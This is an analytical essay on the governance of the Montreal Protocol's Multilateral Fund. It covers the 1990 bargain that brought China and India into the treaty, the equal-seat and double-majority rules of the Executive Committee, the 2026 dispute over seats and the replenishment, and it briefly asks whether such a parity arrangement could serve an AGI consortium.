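# Equal control by donor and recipient states in the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, and whether it would suit an AGI consortium

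## The ozone treaty and the bargain that created its fund

The Montreal Protocol is a treaty under which states phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Governments signed it in September 1987, it took effect in January 1989, and every member of the United Nations now belongs to it. Since 1991, the treaty's Multilateral Fund has paid developing countries' agreed costs of complying. The fund is governed by an Executive Committee (the Committee) of fourteen states, seven from the group of developing countries that can receive the money and seven from the group that includes the donors.

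The ozone layer is a region of the stratosphere, mostly 20 to 25 kilometers up, that absorbs ultraviolet radiation harmful to people, crops and marine life. The first chemicals the treaty listed were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam, spray cans and solvents, and halons, used to put out fires. Both are very stable, which made them safe to handle but also lets them last long enough to reach the stratosphere. Gallagher (1992) explains in *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law* that ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and frees chlorine and bromine, which destroy ozone repeatedly. Common CFCs and halons last 75 to 110 years in the atmosphere, so a ton released in one country adds to a problem that all countries share for most of a century.

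### The treaty's terms

The treaty limits how much of each group of chemicals a state may produce and consume in a year. It defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a ton of CFCs made in one member country and sold to another counts as the buyer's consumption. Each chemical is weighted by its ozone depleting potential. CFC-11, a common CFC, has a weight of 1, and the most destructive halon listed in the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) has a weight of 10. Under the 1987 terms, industrialized countries had to hold their consumption of the main CFCs at its 1986 level, then cut it by 20 percent, and bring it down to half the 1986 level by mid-1999. They only had to freeze their consumption of halons.

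Article 5 of the protocol gave easier terms to developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the original CFCs and halons per person per year. These countries are called Article 5 parties, and all other members are non-Article 5 parties. In 1989 the parties agreed to count as developing the members of the Group of 77, the main coalition of developing countries at the UN, plus Albania, China, Mongolia and Namibia. Bahrain, Malta, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were developing countries but reported consumption above the 0.3-kilogram limit and, Gallagher notes, were temporarily classed as non-Article 5 parties.

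The group outside Article 5 originally included the Soviet Union as well as the United States and Japan, so although the fund's donors come from this group, not every member pays much. It is also the smaller of the two groups. In 2004, 130 of the treaty's 187 parties met the Article 5 test, according to *The Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (Kelly 2004), an evaluation for the World Bank.

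Three hundred grams per person comes to 300,000 tonnes a year for a country of a billion people, which left the most populous developing countries room for enormous growth. They also had time to use it, because an Article 5 party may delay each of the treaty's cuts by ten years. For CFCs, this meant a freeze in July 1999 and a complete end in 2010. The cuts are measured from a baseline, which for the original chemicals is the country's average consumption in 1995–1997 or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever is lower. Until the freeze, consumption could lawfully rise, and a country that used more in the baseline years could get a larger allowance afterwards. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, observed that some developing countries, especially the big producers, did increase their consumption in those years.

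The treaty also limits trade with states outside it. From January 1990, members had to ban imports of the original CFCs and halons from non-members. The 1987 text banned exports to non-members only for Article 5 parties, but a 1990 amendment extended that ban to all members from January 1993. Members then had to list products containing the chemicals and stop importing those from non-members too, and to study whether they could ban imports of goods made with CFCs but not containing any, such as some electronic equipment.

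Members could still trade with a state outside the treaty if the Meeting of the Parties, the yearly meeting of all member states, determined that the state fully complied with the controls and the state had submitted data to prove it. A state could therefore, in principle, avoid the trade limits by accepting the treaty's duties without joining. According to Kelly, the negotiators reasoned that without sanctions, countries that had not signed would have had an economic incentive to produce more, at the expense of industries that obeyed the rules.

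### How the money reaches a factory

The fund pays for incremental cost, which is the extra cost to a country of complying with the treaty, net of any savings. Suppose a refrigerator factory has to spend $400,000 on new machinery to stop using CFCs. Over the period the fund will cover, the replacement chemicals cost $60,000 more than CFCs would have, and the new process saves $30,000. The factory's incremental cost is $400,000 plus $60,000 minus $30,000, or $430,000. This excludes wages, steel and everything else the factory would have bought anyway.

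The *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), sets out the principles the parties adopted for this calculation. They call for the most cost-effective option, forbid double counting and require evaluators to consider savings. Kelly describes the underlying idea as leaving a firm's costs and prices about where they were before the switch. The treaty provides for meeting all "agreed" incremental costs, so a country cannot set the amount on its own.

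The Meeting of the Parties decides, normally every three years, how much donors will pay into the fund, a decision called a replenishment. Each donor's share follows the United Nations scale of assessments, which is based mainly on capacity to pay, and UNEP receives the contributions as the fund's treasurer. Meanwhile, the government of an Article 5 party works with an implementing agency, such as the World Bank or the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), to draw up a national program and then particular projects. The fund's secretariat in Montreal reviews the proposals, and the Committee decides which to approve. The approved money goes to the agency; the World Bank, for instance, holds it in a special trust fund. The agency passes the money on under a grant agreement with the country, and it finally reaches the factory, which buys the new equipment and gives up CFCs.

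### Why China and India could hold out

The Montreal Protocol had no fund when it was adopted in 1987. Its original text obliged members only to "facilitate" subsidies, aid, credits, guarantees or insurance programs for developing countries, and to cooperate in promoting technical assistance. It set no sum and did not specify who had to pay. Many developing countries found this unsatisfactory. Kelly writes that, led by China and India, they insisted that industrialized countries pay all the incremental costs of the phase-out.

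The two countries could insist because they could make CFCs themselves. A developing country that imported its CFCs had a good reason to join, since the trade limits threatened to cut off its supply. The limits put much less pressure on a producer. DeSombre adds that if enough producers had stayed outside, they could have formed their own trading bloc, and the limits would then have undermined membership instead of encouraging it. Mexico was the only CFC-producing developing country that signed at the beginning.

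The worry was about future use, because the countries outside the treaty still used little. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, told the parties in June 1990 that the 60 existing members accounted for over 90 percent of production and consumption. But one estimate at the time, which DeSombre takes from the campaign group Friends of the Earth, was that China and India alone would consume a third of the world's CFCs by 2008. The environmental writer Donella Meadows, in a column from the months before the London meeting, reported that India's use was growing by 30 percent a year and that China planned to supply 200 million households with refrigerators. She warned that the two countries could undo everyone else's reductions.

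Those figures deserve some caution, because a campaign group and a columnist had reason to stress the danger, and 30 percent growth from a small base is weak evidence of where the growth would stop. Still, the capacity was real. China became the world's largest CFC producer after industrialized countries ended their own production in 1996, though partly because those countries had stopped.

New science made the holdouts even more important. Within weeks of the signing in Montreal, researchers measured the deepest ozone hole yet over Antarctica, and a review published the next year linked the loss to CFCs and halons. In May 1989, at the parties' first meeting in Helsinki, more than 80 governments called for phasing out the main CFCs by 2000 at the latest and promised to develop funding mechanisms for developing countries. Halving CFC use in the industrialized world had left some room for growth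 elsewhere, but a goal of zero left none. Each step the existing members took toward that goal therefore made the two large countries' consent more valuable.

### The London bargain

The parties met in London from 27 to 29 June 1990, and 42 non-member states, including China and India, sent delegates. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, told the meeting that the controls could work only if all countries signed, and that industrialized countries had a duty to help finance the additional costs. She said Britain would give at least $9 million to an initial three-year program, and $15 million if other major consumers joined the treaty. Tolba said that the newly industrializing nations still outside the treaty, two of which represented over a third of mankind, needed incentives to "leapfrog the CFC phase" of development.

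The fund as a whole followed the same pattern as the British offer. Kelly reports that ratification by China and India depended on a commitment to raise the interim fund from $160 million to $240 million for 1991–1993. Donors such as Britain, in turn, would pay more if the two countries joined. The $80 million increase was only the first part of what donors would pay for their membership, because donors had now promised under the treaty to meet all agreed incremental costs for years to come. By 2004 the Committee had allocated more than $450 million to China alone.

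The parties set up an interim fund from January 1991 because they wanted money to flow before the amendment creating the permanent fund took effect. That amendment needed 20 ratifications and did not enter into force until August 1992.

After the parties adopted the amendment, India's delegate said that the original treaty had discriminated against developing countries but that the new text met many of their concerns. She said she would recommend it to her government. China's delegate spoke of "useful progress" and said he would recommend ratification. China joined soon afterwards, and India joined in 1992.

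DeSombre judges that the fund had "the intended effect", and the sequence of events supports her, because the grace period and the import ban were already in the 1987 text and had not been enough to bring the two countries in. But the parties changed several things at once in London. They widened the export ban, which made it harder to stay outside the treaty, and added an article on technology transfer, for which developing countries had pressed hard. India's delegate did not single out the fund for thanks. Money therefore seems to have been the largest item in a package that brought the two countries in.

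### The United States changes its position

The United States had at first opposed creating a fund. According to DeSombre, it feared setting a precedent. If it paid developing countries to protect the ozone layer, it could expect them to demand payment for addressing other environmental problems, including climate change, which would cost far more.

By the end of the London meeting, the parties had adopted the fund by consensus and the United States had a seat on the first Committee. A statement that UNEP attributes only to "a major potential contributor" probably records the terms on which the United States came round. The delegate agreed to the program provided that it created no new bureaucracy and relied on existing bodies, with UNEP handling the clearing-house functions, the World Bank financing investments, and UNDP helping with feasibility studies. He added that the program should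 not serve as a precedent for other negotiations. The delegate's American nationality is inferred, but his concern about precedent is exactly the one DeSombre describes.

He got much of what he asked for. The amended treaty names those three bodies to assist the Committee, and its article on the fund ends by saying that the arrangement is "without prejudice" to future ones on other environmental issues. That paragraph was meant to keep the fund from setting a precedent, but ten years later DeSombre found that all the major global environmental agreements negotiated since had provided aid for developing countries' incremental costs.

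The American chemical industry may also have contributed to the change. US producers expected strict rules at home whatever happened abroad, and they had already backed international controls so that foreign competitors would face the same restrictions. Companies developing substitutes stood to gain a world market. These interests also favored bringing China and India into the treaty, which shows a motive for the new American position but does not prove that industry caused it.

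### What each side gave and got

According to the environmental news site Dialogue Earth, the 1990 deal was that developed countries would eliminate CFCs within the decade, developing countries would do so ten years later, and developed countries would contribute to a fund for the costs. This summary is accurate but leaves out details needed to judge what each side conceded.

The non-Article 5 parties committed themselves to ending CFCs and halons by 2000, a much stricter schedule than the 1987 text, which had required them to halve CFCs and freeze halons. They agreed to pay the Article 5 parties' agreed incremental costs with money additional to existing aid. They promised to take "every practicable step" to transfer the best substitutes on fair terms. They also gave up sole control over how their contributions would be spent. Delegates had disputed this point, and the parties settled it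 by giving the two groups balanced representation on the Committee.

In return, the donor states got the prospect of a treaty with no large producer outside it. Their companies, which had to abandon CFCs, would not face rivals that could keep selling them indefinitely. Some of the money would also come back because, as DeSombre points out, much of the fund's spending goes on equipment, chemicals and expertise from firms in developed countries.

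The Article 5 parties kept their ten-year delay and gained a source of money, a share in running it, and an acknowledgment in the treaty that their compliance would depend on the help they received. In return, they gave up the long-term use of a cheap, safe and familiar family of chemicals. This was a bigger concession than the 1987 Montreal schedule had required, since that schedule would eventually have cut their CFCs to half of the baseline, while the London schedule cut them to zero.

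Their gains were also less secure than they appeared. One non-member's delegate pointed out that the arrangement under discussion covered only 1991 to 1993. Another delegate complained that developed countries passed laws against exporting ozone-destroying technology while saying they could not guarantee the transfer of ozone-safe technology.

The timing favored the developing countries, however, and China and India kept the leverage they had brought to London even after they joined. Donors began paying in 1991, but apart from the ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per person, Article 5 parties faced no limit on their CFCs until 1999. Meanwhile, the industrialized countries were closing their own CFC plants, so Article 5 parties had a growing share of what remained. DeSombre thought that this strengthened the developing countries' bargaining position and that they used it in 1999, when they pressed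 for a larger replenishment and Malaysia indicated that it would have to delay its planned phase-out until more funding arrived.

An AGI consortium would be a joint project of several states to develop artificial general intelligence (AI able to do essentially all economically useful work that people do) under shared control. Some proposals for one would offer countries outside it benefits in exchange for not building frontier AI themselves. The question is whether those countries should have as much control over the benefits as the consortium's members, just as Article 5 parties have as much control over the ozone fund's spending as the group that pays for it.

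## Equal seats and the double majority

The delegates who met in London in 1990 treated the developing countries and all the other states in the treaty as two blocs with equal formal power over the fund's money, whatever each bloc paid and however many states it contained. This arrangement is called parity. The delegates could instead have left control to the World Bank, where a country's votes grow with its shareholding and the rich members therefore hold most of them. They could also have set up a new donors' board or given every state in the treaty one vote, as in the UN General Assembly.

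Donors, above all the United States, leaned toward the World Bank, and the American delegate in London apparently insisted on a role for it. Developing countries wanted a fund that answered to the treaty's members. They believed donors owed them the money, and at the Bank they would have had to apply for it to a board where donors held most of the votes.

Donors would have found one vote per state just as hard to accept. Developing countries would outnumber the rest once most of the world had joined. By 2004 they made up just over two-thirds of the parties, so even a two-thirds majority rule would have let them spend the money without any donor's consent. Few governments could have asked their legislatures to pay into such a fund.

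Donor and recipient states held equal numbers of seats, so neither group could outvote the other if each voted together. The World Bank still got a large role, but as an implementing agency under the Committee.

The United States reportedly asked for a permanent seat as well, but the original rules, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee for the Interim Multilateral Fund*, reserve no seat for any named country. Each group selects its own members under these rules, so the United States has only had to persuade the other non-Article 5 parties. It sat on the first Committee and again in 2025 and 2026. A seat that depends on the goodwill of a country's group is less secure than a permanent one, though perhaps not by much for the country expected to pay the most.

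### How the Committee is chosen and run

Under the Ozone Secretariat's current *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee*, Article 5 parties select seven members and non-Article 5 parties select the other seven. The Meeting of the Parties then endorses all fourteen. Separate selection matters as much as the number of seats. If the whole Meeting elected the Committee by majority vote, the Article 5 parties could decide which donors sat on it and favor those least likely to object.

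Members serve for one calendar year. More than 140 states share the seven Article 5 seats, while fewer than 60 share the other seven. If states took equal turns, an Article 5 party would serve about one year in twenty and a non-Article 5 party about one in eight. In practice the turns are uneven. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/19* names the 14 members for 2025, and five of them (Belgium, Cuba, Japan, Lesotho and the United States) served again in 2026.

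The Article 5 group must also spread its seats among regions. Africa, Asia and the Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean have two each. The seventh rotates among those three regions and a fourth, Eastern Europe and Central Asia. In 2025 the rotating seat went to Kyrgyzstan, and in 2026 Brazil, Cuba and Mexico all sat for Latin America and the Caribbean. The London bargain was meant to win the consent of China and India. China held one of the two Asia and Pacific seats in 2025, and India held one in 2026.

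The 1990 design had no regional seats, and neither did the 1997 version of the Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee*. The parties amended the terms in 2004 and 2007, and added regional seats on one of those occasions. The rules set no regional quota for the non-Article 5 group, though it seems to keep a place for an Eastern European state by custom. Lithuania sat for the group in 2025.

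The two groups take turns providing the chair each year, and the group without the chair picks the vice-chair. An Italian chaired the Committee in 2025. Mathatela Ntsatsi of Lesotho is chair for 2026, with Paul Taylor of Australia as vice-chair. Neither office carries a casting vote, so holding the chair does not give a group an eighth vote.

Donors and recipients also have an equal say over the agenda. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Rules of procedure for meetings of the Executive Committee*, the secretariat draws up each provisional agenda in agreement with both the chair and the vice-chair, who always come from different groups. Unfinished items go on the next meeting's agenda unless the Committee decides otherwise. UNEP, UNDP and the World Bank may attend as observers without a vote. The fund also pays the travel costs of members from Article 5 parties. Without that support, a country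 such as Lesotho might have a seat but be unable to afford to attend meetings.

The Committee sets the fund's policies and its criteria for eligible projects, and it divides the budget among the implementing agencies. It approves country programs and every project whose agreed incremental cost exceeds $500,000. It reviews decisions on smaller projects if an Article 5 party disputes them. It also nominates the head of the fund's secretariat, whom the Executive Director of UNEP appoints. The two groups therefore share control of the rules and the staff as well as individual grants.

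On all these matters, the members must first try to agree by consensus. They may vote only when they have "exhausted" all efforts to do so, and a decision then needs a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting that includes a majority of each group. This is called a double majority. The parties have amended other parts of the terms of reference several times since 1990, but they have not changed the wording of this rule. The Committee can change its rules of procedure only by the same double majority, and the Meeting of the Parties must then endorse the change.

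### Ten votes, with four from each group

When all fourteen members vote, a decision needs at least ten votes, because two-thirds of fourteen is nine and a third. It also needs at least four votes from each group of seven. The table shows the main possibilities. Each result would be the same with the groups reversed, because the rule treats them alike.

| Article 5 votes in favor | Non-Article 5 votes in favor | Total | At least ten? | At least four from each? | Result |
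|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 9 | No | No | Fails |
| 7 | 3 | 10 | Yes | No | Fails |
| 7 | 4 | 11 | Yes | Yes | Passes |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | Yes | Yes | Passes |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | Yes | Yes | Passes |
| 5 | 4 | 9 | No | Yes | Fails |

The requirement for a majority in each group changes the result only when seven votes in favor come from one group and three from the other. In every other case with ten or more votes in favor, at least four come from each group, which is a majority of that group.

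Of the 1,471 combinations of members that add up to ten votes or more, the group test excludes 70, fewer than one in twenty. This count makes the test look weaker than it is, because it treats every combination as equally likely. In a fund with donors on one side and recipients on the other, a solid bloc of seven that has won over three members of the other group is one of the likelier combinations. The group test raises the number of allies that bloc needs from three to four.

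Equal seats have a much larger effect than this. If the parties had filled the fourteen seats in proportion to the sizes of the two groups in 2004, the Article 5 parties would have had ten seats, enough to reach the two-thirds threshold alone. With seven seats, they fall three votes short even without the group test.

No single state can veto a decision, however much it pays. On a full Committee, any five members can block a decision, since at most nine others remain to vote in favor. Four members can also block if they all belong to the same group, because only three of their group are then left to vote in favor. But if two Article 5 members and two non-Article 5 members vote against, the other ten can still carry the decision with five votes from each group.

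All of this assumes that everyone votes. Suppose ten members favor a proposal and four non-Article 5 members oppose it. If all four vote against it, they block it. If two of them abstain, the proposal passes, provided abstainers do not count as voting, because the total is then ten to two and the non-Article 5 group has voted three to two in favor. A member that wants to stop a decision therefore has to vote against it openly rather than abstain.

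Abstainers almost certainly do not count as "present and voting". The Committee's rules do not define the phrase, but they refer any gaps to the rules of the Meeting of the Parties, and the usual UN meaning covers only those who vote for or against. The Vienna Convention, the 1985 framework agreement under which states negotiated the Montreal Protocol, defines the phrase that way in its article on amendments.

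In the Committee's voting rule, the phrase "present and voting" appears after the non-Article 5 majority but not after the Article 5 majority. Read very literally, the rule would require the votes of four of the seven Article 5 members even if some of them abstained. The treaty's article on the fund repeats the phrase for each group, which suggests that the difference is accidental.

The group test is also more important than the table implies because it protects a group even when its members abstain or are absent, while equal seats protect a group only when its members vote. Suppose all seven Article 5 members vote for a proposal, three non-Article 5 members vote against it, and the other four abstain or are absent. Seven of the ten votes cast are in favor, which is enough for two-thirds, so the Article 5 members would carry the decision alone if there were no group test. The proposal fails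 under the group test because no non-Article 5 member voted for it.

### Where the group test protects the donors

The Meeting of the Parties has a similar rule for its decisions about the fund, but there the Article 5 parties could reach two-thirds on their own. Each state has one vote. The treaty has 198 parties, but the European Union votes only in place of its member states, so at most 197 votes can be cast. Two-thirds of that, rounded up, is 132, and there are more than 140 Article 5 parties.

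Counting only the parties that attend a meeting changes little. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Sixth Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2026) records 147 parties in Bangkok on the morning of 14 July 2026, and four more that registered later. If all 151 had voted, a two-thirds majority would have been 101. By a rough count, more than 110 of them were Article 5 parties, enough to reach that majority on their own.

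In the full Meeting, the donors' main defense is the group test. A decision about the fund also needs a majority of the non-Article 5 parties that vote, so the developing countries cannot, for example, triple the donors' contributions by themselves. In the Committee, the same test excludes only a few unusual vote splits.

The 1987 treaty had a different safeguard, which favored the heaviest users of the chemicals. When the parties could not agree by consensus on a change to the schedule of cuts, the change needed the votes of two-thirds of the parties voting, and those in favor had to account for at least half of the members' total consumption. Industrialized countries consumed most of the chemicals, so a few of the largest could block a change that nearly everyone else wanted. Developing countries could block a change only with more than a third of the votes.

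In London the parties replaced the consumption test with a requirement for a majority of each group. Developing countries gained most at first, since they could now block a change as a group however little they consumed. The new rule also suited the industrialized (non-Article 5) countries in the longer run, because they were about to give up CFCs and would now keep their power to block as they did so. Under the old rule, that power would have shrunk with their consumption, and by the late 1990s the countries still using the chemicals, most of them developing ones, would have held a growing share of the voting power.

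### Who sits on each side

The Ozone Secretariat's *Executive Committee* page lists seven members for 2026 from the Article 5 parties (Brazil, Cameroon, Cuba, India, Kuwait, Lesotho and Mexico) and seven from the other parties (Australia, Austria, Belgium, France, Japan, Kazakhstan and the United States). The page describes the voting rule as ensuring that "neither donors nor recipients dominate". This is a fair summary of the rule's purpose, but it needs some qualification as a description of the fourteen states.

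The test for Article 5 status has never included income. Kuwait, a rich oil exporter, sits with the recipients, while Kazakhstan, which has a much lower income per person, sits with the donors, though its share under the UN scale of assessments is well below one percent. Kuwait belongs to the Group of 77, and Kazakhstan was part of the Soviet Union, which was outside Article 5. Kyrgyzstan was also part of the Soviet Union, but it held an Article 5 seat in 2025, as did Bahrain, which had once been outside Article 5.

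The double majority gives a veto to a majority of the non-Article 5 seats, but because of these oddities, the largest donors may not be in that majority. If all seven Article 5 members of the 2026 Committee want to loosen a funding rule, and Australia, Austria, Belgium and Kazakhstan vote with them, the change passes by eleven votes to three, over the objections of the United States, Japan and France. Under the UN scale, those three owe the fund several times as much as the other four non-Article 5 members combined.

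The largest recipients can also be outvoted. The seven non-Article 5 members could join Cameroon, Cuba, Kuwait and Lesotho against Brazil, India and Mexico, which have far bigger industries to convert. Parity gives equal weight to the two groups and to the members within each group. States with a great deal at stake might find equality within their group harder to accept than equality between the groups.

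### A voting rule that nobody uses

The Committee is not known to have ever taken a vote. Its members have settled their disagreements by consensus for 35 years, which in UN practice means that they adopt a decision when no member present objects. If the Committee could decide only by consensus, each of its fourteen members would have a veto, and the arithmetic above would matter little.

The voting arithmetic may still matter because members bargain with a possible vote in mind. Under a true unanimity rule, a member that objected alone to a project could hold out indefinitely. On the Committee, it knows that the other thirteen can declare consensus exhausted and outvote it, so it has good reason to accept a modest concession. Four donors that object together have much more bargaining power because they could block the project in a vote. If members reason this way, the Committee will try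 harder to satisfy a large part of either group than one stubborn state, even if no one ever calls a vote.

On this view, parity also helps explain why the members prefer discussion to voting. Neither group can expect to win a vote on a question that divides donors from recipients, so neither gains by cutting the discussion short. A group with a secure majority would be more tempted to do so.

A sceptic could reply that the habit of consensus may have become so strong that members no longer take the threat of a vote seriously. The first member to call a vote would break with decades of practice and then have to work with the same delegations at the next meeting. A large donor that lost a vote could also argue for a smaller replenishment, and a large recipient could slow its phase-out. If the Committee gives way to the United States or China for fear of such steps, it would do so under almost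 any voting rule, and a small country would gain little from its equal vote.

Both accounts predict a lack of votes, so its occurrence does not favor either one. Better evidence would come from comparing how long lone objectors and groups of objectors can hold up a decision. If a single small state could do so for as long as four states from one group could, the voting rule would have very little effect. If lone objectors regularly gave way and groups of four did not, the rule would have a substantial effect.

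Equal power to block may not give donors and recipients equal power to bargain. When the Committee fails to agree on a project, the money stays in the fund and the item moves to the next meeting. The Committee meets two or three times a year, so a factory that needs new equipment may wait four to six months, while the donors lose nothing immediately. Deadlock over a project therefore usually hurts the recipient more, although a long delay also defeats the donors' purpose in creating the fund, which was to phase out the chemicals. Deadlock over a general policy, such as a cost limit, favors the group that prefers the existing policy, because it stays in force until the groups agree to change it.

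### The near-vote of 2026

The best recent evidence about the threat of a vote comes from the parties as a whole and concerns the Implementation Committee, a separate ten-member body that deals with states that miss the treaty's targets. The parties choose its members for two-year terms from candidates nominated by the UN's regional groups.

At the Meeting of the Parties in Nairobi in November 2025, the Eastern European group could not agree on a candidate. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks, reported in its *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) that some of the group's members had been trying to exclude five Central Asian states: Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan. The group had also failed to name anyone for the fund's Executive Committee, so Kazakhstan nominated itself from the floor and got the seat without objection.

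Czechia then nominated itself for the vacant place on the Implementation Committee. Russia objected that only a regional group could put forward a candidate. Czechia's supporters pointed out that Kazakhstan had just nominated itself without opposition. The session chair suspended the meeting for 90 minutes. When it resumed, 24 states, including the United States, Canada, Britain, France and Germany, spoke in favor of putting Czechia on the list. Kyrgyzstan supported Russia. Nobody forced a vote, and shortly after midnight the delegates agreed to hold an extraordinary meeting the following July to fill the seat.

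This episode supports the sceptics. Two states held up a decision that 24 others openly wanted, and the majority chose to wait eight months. The delay mattered because the Implementation Committee could not meet without its full membership, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 14 July 2026* (2026) reported. But the 24 were a small part of the whole and may not have been sure of winning.

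By July 2026 the Eastern European states had two candidates, Azerbaijan and Uzbekistan. Megumi Seki, the head of the Ozone Secretariat, told delegates in Bangkok on 13 July that a vote might be necessary. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Draft report of the forty-eighth meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026), she said it would be the first time in the treaty's 40-year history that the parties had failed to reach consensus. She was referring to the parties, but she would probably not have put it so strongly if the fund's Committee had a record of voting.

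The vote never took place. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), the next day's meeting started almost an hour late while the Eastern European states kept talking. Armenia then announced that they had agreed on Azerbaijan, and Uzbekistan withdrew. The parties elected the new members by acclamation, and the meeting ended after 50 minutes.

One could cite this ending as evidence that voting rules matter even when unused. The quarrel had lasted eight months, and it ended within a day of Seki's warning, on the morning when delegates might have had to vote. The winner was neither Czechia nor a Central Asian state, a compromise one would expect if each side feared losing. But the deadline alone, or embarrassment over a compliance body that could not meet, might have produced the same result. The case does suggest that the prospect of a vote has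 little influence until the vote is near, since it seems to have had no influence in Nairobi, where a vote was only a theoretical possibility.

It also shows a limit of any rule that works through two fixed groups. Czechia, Russia, Azerbaijan and Uzbekistan are all non-Article 5 parties, while Kyrgyzstan, which took Russia's side, is an Article 5 party. The argument was about regional identity and, more fundamentally, relations between Russia and the European Union. The treaty's two groups were designed for disputes between donors and recipients, so parity between them did not help resolve this one.

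The agreement on Azerbaijan left the underlying question open. One proposed compromise would have let the Eastern European group nominate Central Asian states if all 23 of its members agreed. Opponents replied that these states were already full members and should not need anyone's permission. The Ozone Secretariat listed their participation as a separate item on the provisional agenda for the November 2026 Meeting of the Parties in Kigali, but the outcome is unclear.

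On other contested subjects, the Kigali meeting followed the old pattern. The Ozone Secretariat reports that the parties adopted 22 decisions and agreed on the fund's replenishment after talks that ran into the early hours of Saturday. They could not agree on arrangements for new atmospheric monitoring stations and adopted no decision on them. They also failed to agree on measures to improve licensing and combat illegal trade, and deferred that subject until 2027.

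## Who decides how much money the fund has

The Meeting of the Parties decides how much money the fund has, and the Committee decides how to spend it. Developing countries cannot make the Meeting approve more than the donors will accept. The treaty's experts estimated that these countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, but in November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million.

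### Instructions to the experts

A replenishment starts about a year before the decision, when the parties instruct the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, their standing body of expert advisers, on how to estimate the need. These instructions determine what counts as a cost, so delegates argue over single words. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025) reports that in Nairobi in November 2025, some delegations wanted the panel to assess the need for digital tools in servicing refrigerators and air conditioners, while others called this speculative. They settled on asking the panel to "take into account" such tools. Some delegates also objected that the phrase "stable" funding might raise false expectations, but it stayed in because the previous instructions had used it.

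The Committee limits what it will pay for each kilogram of a chemical that a factory gives up. The parties' most important instruction to the panel was probably to use the prices of past projects, which had been lower on average, as well as these limits.

The panel also had to take account of Committee decisions that would require spending in 2027–2029. The equal vote of donors and recipients on the Committee therefore has some indirect influence on the size of the fund. If they agree to raise a cost limit, the panel's next estimate should rise too, although the parties remain free to ignore the estimate.

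### How the panel reached its estimate

Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) now account for nearly all the cost. HCFCs replaced CFCs in many uses and do less damage to the ozone layer. Article 5 parties must cut them to 2.5 percent of the baseline by 2030. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and the parties added them to the treaty in 2016 through the Kigali Amendment. Most Article 5 parties must cut HFCs to 10 percent below their baseline by 2029. Ten others, including India and several Gulf states, only have to freeze them in 2028.

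The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel assigned the estimate to a task force of 18 experts, 12 of them from Article 5 countries, with one Brazilian and one American co-chair. For each country, the task force calculated how much of each chemical the country would have to give up, multiplied that by a cost per kilogram, and spread the result over three-year periods. The panel's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), published in May, put the cost for 2027–2029 at $451–573 million for HCFCs and $702–1,053 million for HFCs. Another $129 million would support governments' ozone offices, the implementing agencies and the fund's own administration, bringing the total to between $1.282 billion and $1.755 billion.

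Much of that range comes from choices about method. The task force offered two timetables for the HFC money. Both cost about $2.3 billion over nine years, but the faster one puts roughly $270 million more into the first three years. Using the Committee's cost limits for HCFCs instead of past prices adds another $122 million. The task force also took 15 percent off the cost of converting factories, because the fund does not pay for foreign-owned firms, and it left out the cost of project management offices. Reversing both decisions would raise the total by around 15 percent.

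Donors most disliked the choice to measure each country's required cut from its baseline. For most Article 5 parties, the HFC baseline is their average use in 2020–2022 plus 65 percent of their HCFC baseline, which can be far above what they use now. Suppose a country has a baseline of 1,000 tonnes and uses 700. It must use no more than 900 by 2029. The panel's method counts the cost of a 100-tonne cut, while a donor can point out that the country is already 200 tonnes below its target. The country might reply that its demand for air conditioning is growing and that, without new equipment, its use will pass 900 tonnes before the deadline. Both arguments are reasonable, and which one applies depends on how fast the country's use is rising.

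### Negotiation between the groups

The two groups debated the estimate in Bangkok in July 2026. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group of the Parties* (2026), Canada, Japan, the European Union and the United States asked for figures based on actual consumption. The American delegate complained that the panel was "costing out scenarios that are maximalist." Australia and the United States said the previous replenishment had far exceeded what Article 5 parties needed.

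Indonesia, Türkiye, China and Lebanon wanted the replenishment to match the needs the panel had identified, and others thought the panel had left things out. Small countries complained that an island state that uses little refrigerant still needs import licenses, trained technicians and a reporting system, which cost much the same however little it uses. The task force agreed, and its co-chair explained, according to the Ozone Secretariat, that fixed costs and training would absorb most of the money for such countries and leave too little for anything else.

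A negotiating group with co-chairs from the Netherlands and the Maldives spent the week drafting requests for a revised estimate. On the last day, Article 5 and non-Article 5 countries consulted separately, then agreed on a text together. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) gives the revised range as $1.230–1.692 billion, only about 4 percent lower at each end than the original.

### The decision in Kigali

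The parties agreed on $695 million at their meeting in Kigali from 2 to 7 November 2026. They sought consensus, as usual, and a vote would have required a majority of each group. The total consists of $360 million in new contributions and $335 million carried over from earlier years, and is 43 percent below the bottom of the panel's revised range.

The table shows every replenishment in millions of dollars, using figures from the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel and, for 2027–2029, the Ozone Secretariat.

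| Period | New contributions | Carried over, with interest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–1993 | 240 | – | 240 |
| 1994–1996 | 455 | 55 | 510 |
| 1997–1999 | 466 | 74 | 540 |
| 2000–2002 | 440 | 36 | 476 |
| 2003–2005 | 474 | 99 | 573 |
| 2006–2008 | 400 | 70 | 470 |
| 2009–2011 | 400 | 90 | 490 |
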